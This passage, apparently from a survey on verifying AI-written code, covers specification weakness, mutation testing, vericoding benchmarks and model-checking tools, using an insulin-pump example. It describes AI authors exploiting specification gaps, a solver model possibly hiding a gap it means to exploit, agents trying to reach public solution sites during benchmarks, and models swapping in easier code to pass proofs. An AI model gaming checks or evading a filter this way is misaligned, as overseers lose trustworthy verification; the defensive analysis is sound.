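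To prove weakness, they need two programs that both verify against the unchanged specification, and one input on which the programs return different outputs. To prove strength, they call the method twice on equal inputs and have Dafny prove that the outputs agree. Dafny knows about a call only what the contract states, so the proof can't draw on the code inside. It has to establish that

Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′

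for every valid x and all outputs y and y′. Anyone with Dafny can recheck either kind of evidence.

Silva and colleagues settled 3,910 methods from two benchmarks in this way. In one benchmark, human annotators had judged every specification. The published counts imply that the annotators had called 185 strong, and 19 of those (about 10%) were weak. In the other, a language model had written a supposedly strong specification and a weaker one for each problem. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak.

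A specification can be weak in this sense and still be correct. For example, a request for any shortest route between two towns may have several good answers. A strong specification can also require the wrong output. One specification in the human-labelled benchmark allowed only one output for each input, and it wasn't the one in the task description.

These are small exercises, but verified systems have had similar gaps. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study of IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. The researchers in that study disabled the code that discards repeated requests, as an untrusted author could have done, and the system still passed verification.

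### Start with trivial programs

The acceptor should look for gaps in the specification before asking an untrusted author for code. The easiest test is to write a few programs that do almost nothing and submit them to the verifier with the specification unchanged. One returns a constant such as 0 or the empty list, another returns its input, and a third leaves all stored data as it was. If any of these programs verifies but isn't what the owner wants, the specification has a gap. For example, a sorting specification that doesn't require an ordered result accepts the program that returns its input, and one that requires only an ordered result accepts the program that returns the empty list.

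This test finds a large share of weak specifications. Of the 431 weak specifications in their sample, Silva and colleagues exposed 68.7% just by replacing the whole program with default outputs. Adding a second change, which swapped the first two elements of a list, raised this to 77.0%. The two changes produced 1% of the variants that their full search would have tried.

One specification they caught was for a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The benchmark had labelled the specification strong, but its postcondition required only that the answer be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 therefore also verifies, although the original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

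### Check examples on both sides

Next, the acceptor collects pairs of inputs and outputs, some of which the specification must accept and some of which it must reject. For LC0033 and the input [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], a short collection might look like this:

| Output | What the owner wants | LC0033 | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] | accept | accepts | accepts |
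| [0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 9, 123] | reject | rejects | rejects |
| [5, 3, 2, 9, 0, 123] | reject | rejects | rejects |
| [0, 2, 3, 5, 9] | reject | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | reject | accepts | rejects |

The first three rows alone would not have revealed the fault in the specification. To find it, someone has to think of trying an output with elements missing, and the person who wrote the formula evidently did not think of that case.

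If the specification can run as a program, checking an example is easy. Otherwise it takes a proof, and a failure to find one is hard to interpret. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* used proofs to score specifications that models had written in Rocq, with an average of 756 good examples and 10 bad ones per problem. If a model proves that a specification accepts a bad example, the specification is too weak. If the model finds no proof, the specification may reject the example, or the model may just be poor at proofs. Ruling out the second explanation requires a proof that the specification rejects the example. The study skipped that proof whenever the model judged that the specification rejected the example, because such proofs can be harder. An acceptor facing an untrusted author shouldn't rely on a model's judgement in place of that proof.

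### Count the mutants that survive

Mutation testing makes many small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a statement. Each changed program is called a mutant. Programmers normally use mutants to find out whether their tests catch errors. Here the verifier checks the mutants against the specification.

Suppose a tool generates 40 mutants. Four of them behave exactly like the original on every input, so the specification ought to accept them. The verifier rejects 27 of the other 36. The score is

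27 / (40 − 4) = 75%.

The nine survivors are more useful than the score because each is a wrong program that the specification allows. The acceptor reads them, adds properties that exclude them, and reruns the test.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutated 794 Dafny programs, producing 118,458 mutants. On average, the specifications rejected 82% of them. This score does not exclude mutants that are equivalent to the original program. One person then spent eight hours examining 284 surviving mutants from 24 files and found that 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 pointed to real weaknesses in the specifications, and 50 remained unclear.

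Five weak specifications accounted for the 77 mutants. One, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a procedure that left the tree unchanged would pass. Three others had much the same fault as LC0033. They covered programs that compare two arrays and return, for instance, the elements common to both, and they accepted the empty list as output.

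A mutation score can make a strong specification look weak or a weak one look strong. Silva and colleagues looked at 324 methods whose specifications their automatic search had proved neither strong nor weak. In this group, equivalent mutants kept 61 of the 72 strong specifications below 100%, while 21 weak ones scored 100%. These were the hard cases, so the score is probably more reliable on ordinary ones. Running the original and each surviving mutant on the same inputs helps with the problem of equivalent mutants, since one different output shows that a mutant isn't equivalent.

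The second problem matters more when the author is untrusted. A mutant can fail to verify just because it keeps the original program's loop invariants, which no longer fit. An author who wanted that program would write new invariants, and it might well verify with them. So a rejected mutant doesn't show that the specification rules out its behaviour. Mutants also differ only slightly from a correct program, and a hostile author has no reason to stay that close to one.

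### Ask for the worst program

A more direct test is to give the specification to a second model, or to a person, and ask for the most harmful program that verifies. The solver should not see the first author's code, but needs to know where the program will run and what would count as harm. For the pump and P1, a competent solver would soon produce Surge. The model that solved LC0033 with an empty list was only trying to pass, but this kind of search should find answers like that.

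The acceptor doesn't have to trust the solver, because the verifier checks every program the solver submits. Silva and colleagues likewise check the evidence that a specification is too weak, which may come from their own tool, a person or a language-model agent. A fixed validator checks that the specification is unchanged and that the alternative program contains no unproved assumptions, then reruns Dafny.

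A search that finds no gap in the specification is much weaker evidence than one that finds a gap. The solver may lack the skill, or it may be the same model as the author and deliberately fail to report a gap that it plans to exploit. It seems sensible to choose a model from a different developer and to include a few specifications with known gaps. If the solver misses those gaps, then finding none in the real specification is little evidence that none exist.

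For a small contract, the acceptor can also have a constraint solver search for an input x and two different outputs that both satisfy Q. This takes no programming skill, but the result doesn't show which output, if either, would hurt anyone.

### Compare with a second specification

Two people who formalise the same requirement separately may leave out different things. CLEVER uses this to test models. The model must write a specification from a description without seeing the reference specification, then prove in Lean that the two are equivalent, meaning they accept the same outputs for every input.

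The acceptor gains most by trying to prove separately that each specification implies the other. The repaired specification for LC0033 implies the original, because a list with the right members, each occurring once, satisfies the original. The original does not imply the repaired version, because for the input [5] the original accepts the empty list and the repaired version does not. The acceptor can show this input and output to the owner, who can decide which specification is right without reading either.

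The comparison has been criticized as a way of scoring models. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* reports a success rate of 0.621% on CLEVER's full task, or one problem in 161, and objects that nobody can tell whether a failure comes from the specification, the program or the proof. *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, points out that the comparison assumes a sound and complete reference, which real projects do not have. CLEVER did not always have one either. Its reference for LC0033 was faulty, so a model could not have proved a correct specification equivalent to it, but could have matched it by repeating the fault. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of the scoring, produced a corrected copy of the benchmark.

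An acceptor who treats neither version as correct avoids most of these objections. The remaining worry is that both writers worked from the same description and missed anything it left out.

### When the author supplies everything

Stanford AI Lab's *Clover* extends the idea of comparison to three texts: the code, its formal annotations and its documentation. It makes six checks:

1. Dafny verifies the code against the annotations.
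2. A model writes new code from the annotations alone, and tests compare it with the original code.
3. A model writes new documentation from the annotations, and a model compares it with the original documentation.
4. A model writes new annotations from the documentation, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the original ones.
5. A model writes new documentation from the code, again for a model to compare.
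6. A model writes new code from the documentation, again for tests to compare.

Clover accepts a submission only if it passes all six checks. The researchers tested it with GPT-4 on 60 textbook programs, each in one correct and three incorrect versions. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct versions, or 52 when they repeated each check ten times, and it rejected every incorrect one. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the programs were very simple and later models are far better at writing Dafny.

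The second check can miss a weak specification. Given LC0033's formula, a model may guess that the program should sort a list and remove duplicates, and write one that does, supplying a requirement the formula omits. If the original code does the same, the two programs agree and the check doesn't reveal the omission. It would be better to ask the model for the worst program the formula allows.

Clover can also miss an error that all three texts share. Suppose the hospital limits the pump to 10 units an hour, but an untrusted author writes 100 in the documentation, the specification and the code. All six checks can pass, because they compare the texts only with one another. The checks are useful against haphazard slips, since the same slip is unlikely to appear in all three texts, but an author who wants a wrong program accepted can make the texts agree.

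The checks regain some value if the hospital writes the documentation itself and uses a model other than the author for the reconstructions. Checks 4 and 6 then compare the author's work with something the author did not write. But the documentation is in ordinary language and can be as incomplete as any specification.

### How well models write specifications

If a model drafts the specification, it matters how often the draft is too weak. Studies from 2026 report very different success rates, mostly because their tasks and definitions of success differ.

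*CodeSpecBench* (2026) tests how well models write specifications that run as code. A specification passes only if it accepts correct behaviour and rejects incorrect behaviour. For single functions, the best model, GPT-5-mini, wrote specifications that passed 47.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 46.2%. Models did better at accepting correct behaviour than at rejecting incorrect behaviour, so their specifications tended to be too loose. For tasks drawn from whole code repositories, the pattern reversed, and many specifications were too strict or wrong.

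Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, found a larger imbalance. They had models insert assertions inside correct programs, then ran the assertions on those programs and on mutants. Assertions from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest model they tested this way, scored 0.90 for valid syntax and 0.63 for holding on correct runs, but only 0.26 for rejecting mutants. One weak assertion they cite is that a list's length is at least 0, which is true of every list. Training models on assertions that had already caught mutants raised the rejection score by up to 358%, from a low base.

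In the Rocq study, six models each wrote specifications for 164 short programming problems. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced 46 (28.05%) that passed every test, and the weakest produced two. Here, by contrast, no specification that accepted all the good examples was found to accept a bad one. The researchers attribute this to thorough tests and simple problems. The study's design may also have contributed. The models saw a correct program along with the description, which an acceptor who writes the specification first cannot provide, and the study often relied on a model's judgment that a bad example had been rejected.

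The 28% is also hard to interpret as a measure of skill at writing specifications. The same prover could confirm only 30.49% of the specifications that human experts wrote for these problems, so the prover's weakness may explain most of the unconfirmed 72%. Syntax also explains some of it, since 22% of Gemini's specifications did not compile.

Results are worse for TLA+, a language for describing how the state of a whole system may change. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) used a model checker to examine every state each generated specification could reach and test whether the required properties held. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% if it was given the names the checker expected. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+.

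*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications using four prompting methods. With one method, 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%) passed the model checker. With the other three, none did, but those zeros came from missing modules and clashing directories, so they are weak evidence of whether the models understood the systems.

Several of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better. Even so, an acceptor should expect a model's draft to contain gaps and test it like any other draft. A "weak" or "strong" label on the draft is not a reliable guide to its strength. Silva and colleagues examined ten cases in which a specification labelled weak was actually strong. In five of them, the model's "strong" specification for the same task had no postcondition.

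### Intentions nobody wrote down

Each of these tests compares the specification with an example, a correct program, a second formalisation, or an idea of what would be harmful. Somebody must already have written or thought of these, so none of these tests can show that the specification covers everything the owner wants.

P3 is strong in Silva and colleagues' sense because it determines every dose. Suppose the pump's log uses local time, and the clocks go back from 2:00 to 1:00 one night in autumn. The patient receives 10 units at 1:50. Twenty minutes later the clock shows 1:10, and the controller adds up the doses logged between 0:10 and 1:10. This excludes the 1:50 dose, so the controller delivers another 10 units. The patient has now received 20 units in 20 minutes, although the controller followed P3 exactly as formalised.

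No mutant would reveal this, and neither would a second specification by someone who also wrote "the past 60 minutes" without examining the phrase. A solver searching for the worst program might find it, but only if its model of the pump lets the clock go backward. The clinician would object at once to a printed run that showed 20 units delivered in 20 minutes, so the hospital should show her runs as well as formulas.

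## Having an AI write the code and the proof together

Once the hospital has tested and frozen its specification, it can ask a model for a program and a proof. Bursuc and colleagues call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model writes code from a plain-language request and nobody proves anything about it. Vericoding mostly works by trial and error, with the verifier reporting errors after each failed attempt.

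### Generate, check, repair

The vericoding benchmark uses a simple version of the loop.

1. The acceptor prepares a file with the definitions and the specification. It has marked holes for the code, the proof and any helper lemmas.
2. The model reads the file and returns text for the holes only, so it has no opportunity to rewrite the specification.
3. A filter searches this text for constructs that switch off checking, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.
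4. A script puts the text into the original file and runs the verifier.
5. If the filter and the verifier both pass the file, the task is solved. Otherwise the model gets the error messages and tries again, until it runs out of attempts.

Here is a small example in Dafny, for a pump that needs to add up a list of doses:

```
ghost function Sum(doses: seq<int>, n: nat): int
  requires n <= |doses|
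{
  if n == 0 then 0 else Sum(doses, n - 1) + doses[n - 1]
}

method Total(doses: seq<int>) returns (total: int)
  ensures total == Sum(doses, |doses|)
{
  // hole for the model to fill
}
```

`Sum(doses, n)` is the sum of the first n doses, and `|doses|` is the length of the list. The word `ghost` means that the function exists only for the verifier, so the model can't fill the hole by calling it. A first attempt might be:

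```
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |doses| {
    total := total + doses[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

This code is correct, but Dafny reports that it cannot prove the postcondition. It knows about a loop only what the invariants state, and there are none, so after the loop it knows nothing useful about `total`. With that message, the model can add two lines:

```
  while i < |doses|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |doses|
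    invariant total == Sum(doses, i)
  {
```

Now the proof succeeds. Both invariants hold at the start, each pass adds one dose to both sides of the second invariant, and when the loop stops, i equals the length of the list. The repair didn't change any line the pump would run. This is typical, since Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily but have more trouble with invariants and proof steps.

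The model may also change the code between attempts, switching to a different algorithm that satisfies the same specification if the current one is hard to prove correct.

In a proof assistant, the model has to write more of the argument itself. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how its author used the coding agent Claude Code to formalise an old research paper in Lean. The agent ran the build, read the errors and revised the proof. This often worked after several rounds, but fairly often the agent got stuck and kept trying much the same fix. The most harmful mistakes were rare ones in which the agent got a concept wrong, wrote the error into its comments, and later relied on those comments. These mistakes caused no build errors, and the author thinks they made the project take longer than it would have by hand.

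### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in September 2025: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They drew on earlier verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used models to translate many specifications between languages. After compilation and quality checks, 10,868 remained. Nine models had five attempts per task, or ten for BigNum, a set of hard tasks about arithmetic on very long numbers.

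| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one model | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| BigNum tasks solved by at least one model | 48% | 5% | 13% |

The 82%, 44% and 27% are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved, though people often quote them as if they were a single model's success rates. An acceptor who pays to run all nine can get these higher rates, because the verifier picks out the answers that pass. But each extra attempt is also another chance to find a program that passes only because of a gap in the specification.

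Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between languages. Dafny has uniform mathematical types, while Verus distinguishes the numbers used in specifications from the machine integers that run, so proofs have to deal with overflow. Translated specifications often confuse the two kinds of number. Verus is also newer, so models have been trained on less of it. For Lean, they point out that models have learned mainly from mathematical proofs, and that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while their loop showed it to the model only five times.

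The tasks differ between the columns, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the language. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. The order stayed the same, with Gemini 3 Flash solving 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

Models do better when someone else has written the code. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 tasks, the model receives a finished program and only has to get it through the verifier. The best score by a single model rose from 68% for Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 about a year later. Bursuc and colleagues also report 96%, but that figure again combines the results of all their models, so it isn't comparable with the 68%.

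### Scores up to late 2026

Scores in Lean have since risen. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks. With the original loop and no extended reasoning, newer closed models from American companies did about as well as their predecessors. When Yao let the models work as agents that could search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. This fits the explanation that the earlier models got too little feedback, although the library search must have helped too.

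*VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, shows a similar rise, but the highest scores come from companies. In 2025, *VERINA* reported that OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of the statements in one try. The best specialised prover managed 11.2%, and repeated repair raised the rate to at most 20.1%. That December, Harmonic claimed 96.8% for its prover, Aristotle. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* explains that this figure combines 160 specifications that Aristotle proved (84.7%) with 23 that it showed to be false. Those 23 are notable because the benchmark's reference programs had all passed their tests.

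Logical Intelligence (2026) then announced a score of 100% for its agent, Aleph, and said that the benchmark's authors had confirmed it. The company's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* acknowledges that *VERINA* has no public leaderboard, so the company's statement is the only evidence of the confirmation. If Harmonic's counterexamples are right, a perfect score is possible only if disproofs were counted or the agent was tested on a corrected copy of the benchmark. Preliminary tests for *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* give some independent support for high scores. Agents built on Claude Code did best on the part of *VERINA* known to be correct, and Aristotle came close behind.

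*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is harder because its 500 proof tasks come from 23 real Lean projects, where proofs depend on long chains of project-specific definitions. The code and the statement are fixed, so the model writes only the proof. Gemini 3 Pro solved 34.8% of the tasks when it had to find the relevant definitions in the whole project, and 41.0% when they were picked out for it. Each task allowed eight samples with up to three repairs.

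The much higher figures reported for VeriSoftBench come from a subset of 100 tasks that Xin and colleagues prepared so that Aristotle could run on them. In this subset, the prover is also given the lemmas that precede the theorem in its file. Aristotle solved 69% and Gemini 65%, but Gemini solved only 41% without those lemmas. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports 94% for Aleph, also on 100 tasks.

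Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, has since tested general coding agents on the subset. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, without special proving tools, solved between 93 and 100 tasks for $68 to $157 per run. Lwin didn't rerun Aleph, but these results make its score believable. He is promoting his own proving framework, but he had no obvious reason to inflate the results of agents running without it. The results don't show how the agents would do on the full 500 tasks, which he didn't test.

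The same agents solved only 82 to 89 under a stricter rule that excludes proofs relying on unfinished proofs or on compiled code that the kernel doesn't check. Some lemmas already in the projects rely on these, and a new proof that uses such a lemma inherits the weakness. Lwin found no case of an agent adding its own axiom. Anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's work should ask for the stricter count.

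Lwin also found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks through Codex but 67 through another agent program, OpenCode, so a score reflects the whole setup and not just the model. Access to the published proofs also matters when comparing scores, because agents in some early runs had it and produced near copies. Lwin checked the records of 86 tasks from a later run with a network filter and found that agents had tried to reach public code sites 425 times, during 26 of those tasks. The filter refused every request, and nobody knows whether any would have led to a solution.

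### Larger programs

Real software needs many proofs that fit together. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) takes 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust and verified with Verus. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 83% to 100% of them, depending on the project, at an average of $2 to $33 and 1 to 32 minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81%, compared with 92% on a set of small algorithmic tasks.

Results on other Verus projects are lower. *KVerus* (2026) reports a system that solved 183 of 359 project-level tasks (51.0%). Specifications in one of its projects averaged 193 lines, compared with 8 in a common set of small tasks, and the proofs needed many more lemmas from other files. *SeVerus* (2026) argues that even VeruSAGE-Bench doesn't fully reproduce the conditions an agent would face on a real project.

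In all three, the agent proves properties of code that already exists. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write the code as well, for 43 whole Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects within the 90-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

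The number of completed projects is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to accept the code. If a model proves 87% of the hospital's properties, the rest may be true but hard to prove, or the code may violate them. Nine of GPT-5.5's sixteen unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left to prove, usually in a cluster that depended on a few invariants the agent never found. In the completed projects, most of the proof text was in helper lemmas, and nearly all of these projects had lemmas used to prove several specifications.

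Specifications requiring an output to cover or account for every relevant input failed most often, at 47.1%. LC0033 accepted the empty list because it lacked such a requirement. So the properties that close a gap in a specification may also be the hardest for models to prove, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to drop them.

Newer models have probably improved on this. Lwin reports that GPT-6 Astra produced a Lean development of 28,600 lines in 233 files, which both Lean's kernel and an independent one accepted. The development proves a theorem about a logical calculus, and a person helped with recovery and strategy. The case therefore shows that agents can sustain very long proofs, but not that they can write a large application unaided.

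### Automated verifier or proof assistant?

With an automated verifier, the author has to write less of the proof. In the Dafny example, the solver needed only two invariants to complete it. In Lean, the author would normally also have to spell out the induction, though Lean has some solver-like automation. Solvers are quick on simple formulas. Galois mentions that Amazon runs one a billion times a day to check access rules for its cloud storage.

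People disagree about which tools give a model better feedback. *VERINA* argues for proof assistants, because a solver is a black box whose failures are hard to debug, while in Lean the model can see which step failed. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in practice. In Dafny, repair rounds tripled Gemini's success rate and models could concentrate on the logic, whereas in Verus and Lean they kept making syntax and semantic errors. But Yao's and Lwin's agents did very well in Lean with more calls and better tools, and the Galois author's agent improved as soon as it could query the state of a proof. I expect the advantage of visible steps to depend on whether the loop lets the model look at them.

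Version changes can cause problems with both kinds of tool. A new solver version may search differently and fail to prove a formula it used to prove, even if the code and specification haven't changed. Advice written for another version of Verus can also be wrong, so KVerus gives its model knowledge matched to the installed version. Lean's kernel doesn't search, so it will accept the same finished proof every time, but updates to Lean's libraries can break the text from which Lean builds that proof. The VeriSoftBench subset has only 100 tasks because moving more of them to the library version that Aristotle needed would have taken too much manual work. With either tool, the acceptor should record the exact versions and keep them available.

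Proof assistants have a smaller trusted base, since a small kernel replaces the solver and the translation into its formulas. Lean can also export a proof for a second, independently written kernel to check, as Lwin did for some of his results. But a kernel does not check whether the definitions are right. More than 60% of the Lean code in the Galois project consisted of definitions, and its author says it would take an arduous audit to be certain of them. A Lean proof may also be about a Lean program, while the pump runs Rust or Ada. Translating the pump's code into Lean adds the translator to the trusted base, whereas Verus and SPARK work directly on the source code.

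By late 2026, models can work well enough with both automated verifiers and proof assistants that the choice between them need not depend on which makes proof easier. For the pump, an automated verifier seems sensible for run-time errors and simple bounds such as P1 and P2. A proof assistant is worth the extra work where the mathematics is difficult, or where the acceptor fears that the author will look for a bug in the solver.

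### What a high success rate leaves out

Weak specifications can raise benchmark scores. Bursuc and colleagues excluded 4,006 Lean tasks from their main results because their specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of these, compared with 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. Faulty specifications can also lower scores. The audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. The best agent completed up to 96.2% of the entries with sound premises from start to finish.

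Sometimes no good specification is available. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) describes companies raising large sums to verify AI-written code, including Axiom Math, valued at $1.6 billion. It also quotes Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon: "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." A benchmark cannot include tasks for which nobody managed to write a specification, so its score does not measure performance on them.

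Size is another limit. Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark have solutions under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often.

The scores also don't distinguish between programs that meet the specification. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one. The new code was correct and satisfied all 250 specifications, while agents that had to verify the original algorithms proved only 201. The specifications didn't include speed, so the agents gave it up. The slower code was harmless here, but it might not be in a pump with a two-second deadline.

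Bursuc and colleagues added a plain-language description to the formal specification in the tasks from *VERINA*, and success did not improve significantly. The hospital should probably supply a description anyway, because it may lead an honest author to write Trim instead of Idle. That improvement would not show up in the benchmark results, since both count as successes. An author that wants to do harm can ignore the description.

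## Checking code in ordinary languages with hybrid toolchains

Most AI-written code is in C, Rust, Python or a configuration language, and it has no contracts or loop invariants for a verifier to use. In 2024, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford tried to solve this in *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, which updates Necula and Lee's method by having a model answer a programmer's request with Dafny code and a proof. The tool attaches a precondition to every call that might break a chosen safety property, so the programmer doesn't have to write a specification. Dafny then checks that the new code meets those preconditions. The method worked in a case study on blocking file names that reach outside a permitted folder, but it produces Dafny code even when the programmer needs Python.

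Later toolchains work on code in the language it was written in. A language model supplies missing parts, such as contracts, invariants, proofs or a translation, and a solver or kernel checks some of them. Whoever accepts the code needs to know which parts go unchecked, because a mistake in one of them can let a bad program through.

### How far a bounded check reaches

Bounded model checking searches every run of a program up to a fixed length for a violation. It needs no invariants, and when it finds a violation it gives the input that causes it. Suppose the pump keeps its last eight doses in an array, and this C function adds up the first n of them:

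```
int total(const int *doses, int n) {
  int sum = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    sum += doses[i];
  return sum;
}
```

With a bound of 8, the checker replaces the loop with eight copies of its body, each of which runs only if i < n. It turns the unrolled code into a formula that is true for any input that makes the code read outside the array, and a solver searches for such an input. The eight copies read `doses[0]` to `doses[7]`, which all exist, so the solver finds none. But if n is 9, the original program makes a ninth pass, which the checker did not examine, and reads `doses[8]`, past the end of the array.

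The tool can check whether the bound is large enough by adding an unwinding assertion after the last copy, which requires that the loop has finished. Here the assertion fails, and the solver returns an input such as n = 9. If the function has the precondition n ≤ 8, the assertion holds and the eight copies cover every permitted run. The result is then as strong as an unbounded proof, provided every caller respects the precondition.

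A pump controller's main loop runs until someone switches the pump off, so no bound on the number of passes covers every run. At one pass per second, a bound of 64 passes covers about a minute. If the checker allows any clock reading, it will still find code that switches to Surge on a particular date, but it will miss code that counts its passes and switches at the hundredth. To cover every pass, the tool again needs an invariant strong enough to rule out the violation.

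### Contracts inferred from the code

Someone has to tell a model checker what to check, and a large program is too much for one query. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to address both problems. Their tool, BMC-Agent, takes plain C or Rust source and works through it one function at a time.

1. An agent reads the function and some of the places that call it, then proposes a precondition and a postcondition.
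2. A second agent chooses the loop bound, optional checks such as integer overflow, and which called functions to include in full. Stubs replace the others. A stub may return any value that the called function's postcondition allows.
3. The model checker searches for a violation within the bound.
4. If it finds one, the tool investigates whether the violation is real. It repeats the check with the actual called functions, asks the solver whether callers could supply the bad input, and tries to trigger the fault in a compiled program. An agent then judges whether the situation could arise in the deployed system.
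5. If the violation isn't real, an agent proposes a stricter contract. The solver checks the new clause against the known callers, and the function goes back to step 3.

One example is a function that reads four bytes from an address. The agent's first precondition requires only that the address not be null. The model checker finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it. No caller in the program passes such an address, so the agent changes the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the function passes. The function could still read out of bounds if another program called it with a shorter buffer.

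Making a contract stricter can hide a real bug, because a precondition that excludes the failing input always removes the violation. Step 5 checks callers to prevent this, but it covers only the callers visible to the tool, and an untrusted author probably wrote those too.

Such checks also cannot establish that the code does what its owner wants, because the contracts come from the code and describe only what it does. Given Idle, BMC-Agent could infer that the dose is always 0 and then confirm it. Without help from the owner, it can find mostly run-time errors.

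BMC-Agent finds those bugs well. On VibeOS, a small operating system written largely by AI, it reported 43 possible bugs in 600 functions, and the researchers confirmed 21 by reading the source. Each function took about 85 seconds and cost about $0.15. FM-Agent, a rival that relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, reported 120 possible bugs, of which 20 were confirmed. Six of FM-Agent's bugs broke a function's intended contract. In one, a sound driver reports success after a failure. BMC-Agent found no bugs of this kind, which is expected because it gets its contracts from the code.

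Results on mature software are perhaps more convincing, because outsiders judged some of them. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the researchers' 42 proposed fixes. The researchers also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects, including seven in a C compiler that Claude had mostly written.

For an acceptor, clean verdicts matter more than bug reports. On 29 Linux driver tasks that each contained a reachable error, BMC-Agent found the error in 18 and declared none of the other 11 safe. CBMC, the model checker it used, found 10 on its own. A clean verdict means that the selected checks hold within the loop bound, assuming the inferred contracts hold. The acceptor should therefore ask for the contracts and bounds with the verdict, and read the preconditions of any function that receives outside input.

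### Unbounded proofs about C

AutoRocq, the tool in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, proves that a C program has a given property, such as the absence of overflow, on every run. Frama-C, an established C analysis platform, turns the program and its annotations into lemmas for Rocq. An agent then tries to prove each lemma one step at a time. It can search Rocq's libraries for useful facts, and it gets the error message when a step fails.

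Frama-C can't infer loop invariants, so a language model proposes them and another Frama-C component tests them. Testing can expose a false invariant but can't prove that an invariant is true. If a false invariant passes the tests, verification will still fail, because one of the lemmas states that the invariant holds, and that lemma will have no proof. Of the 641 lemmas in the evaluation, 285 concerned loop invariants. The acceptor must still trust the property itself, Frama-C's account of what C means, and the Rocq kernel.

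One lemma required showing that a number between −9 and 10 must be 10 if its square is at least 100. AutoRocq proved it in 157 seconds, after 48 failed steps, whereas a human expert took 20 minutes.

AutoRocq proved 198 of the 641 lemmas (30.9%), at an average cost of $1.22 per lemma. The lemmas came from 131 programs averaging 43 lines. A program counts as verified only when all its lemmas have proofs, so 30.9% is not the share of programs verified. Nobody knows how many of the unproved lemmas are true. For functions in the Linux kernel, such as those that copy memory and strings, AutoRocq proved 12 of 60 lemmas, or 18 when it could also call automatic provers.

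The agent ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. Lean scores have risen since then, which suggests that a current model would do much better.

### When the model also translates

Python has fewer verification tools than C. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) uses a language model to add types to a Python function and translate it into WhyML, a language made for verification. The model also writes the specification. The solver Alt-Ergo then tries to prove that the WhyML program meets the specification. If the proof fails, the model gets the error log and tries again, up to ten times.

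The test used Claude Sonnet 4 on ten textbook functions. Only bubble sort remained unproved after ten attempts. Functions with simple branches took 1.5 attempts on average, and those with while-loops took 5.5.

In two of the successes, the solver verified a program that differed from the Python code, and nothing checked that the two programs behaved alike. For a function that adds up an array, the model repeatedly failed to verify a loop, and on its tenth attempt it replaced the loop with a simple recursive function. For binary search, the model had trouble with Python's floating-point numbers, so it tried real numbers and then integers, which worked.

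This is the translation gap: the program in the proof may not be the program that runs. Suppose the pump's controller contains this function:

```
def total(doses):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, len(doses)):
        s = s + doses[i]
    return s
```

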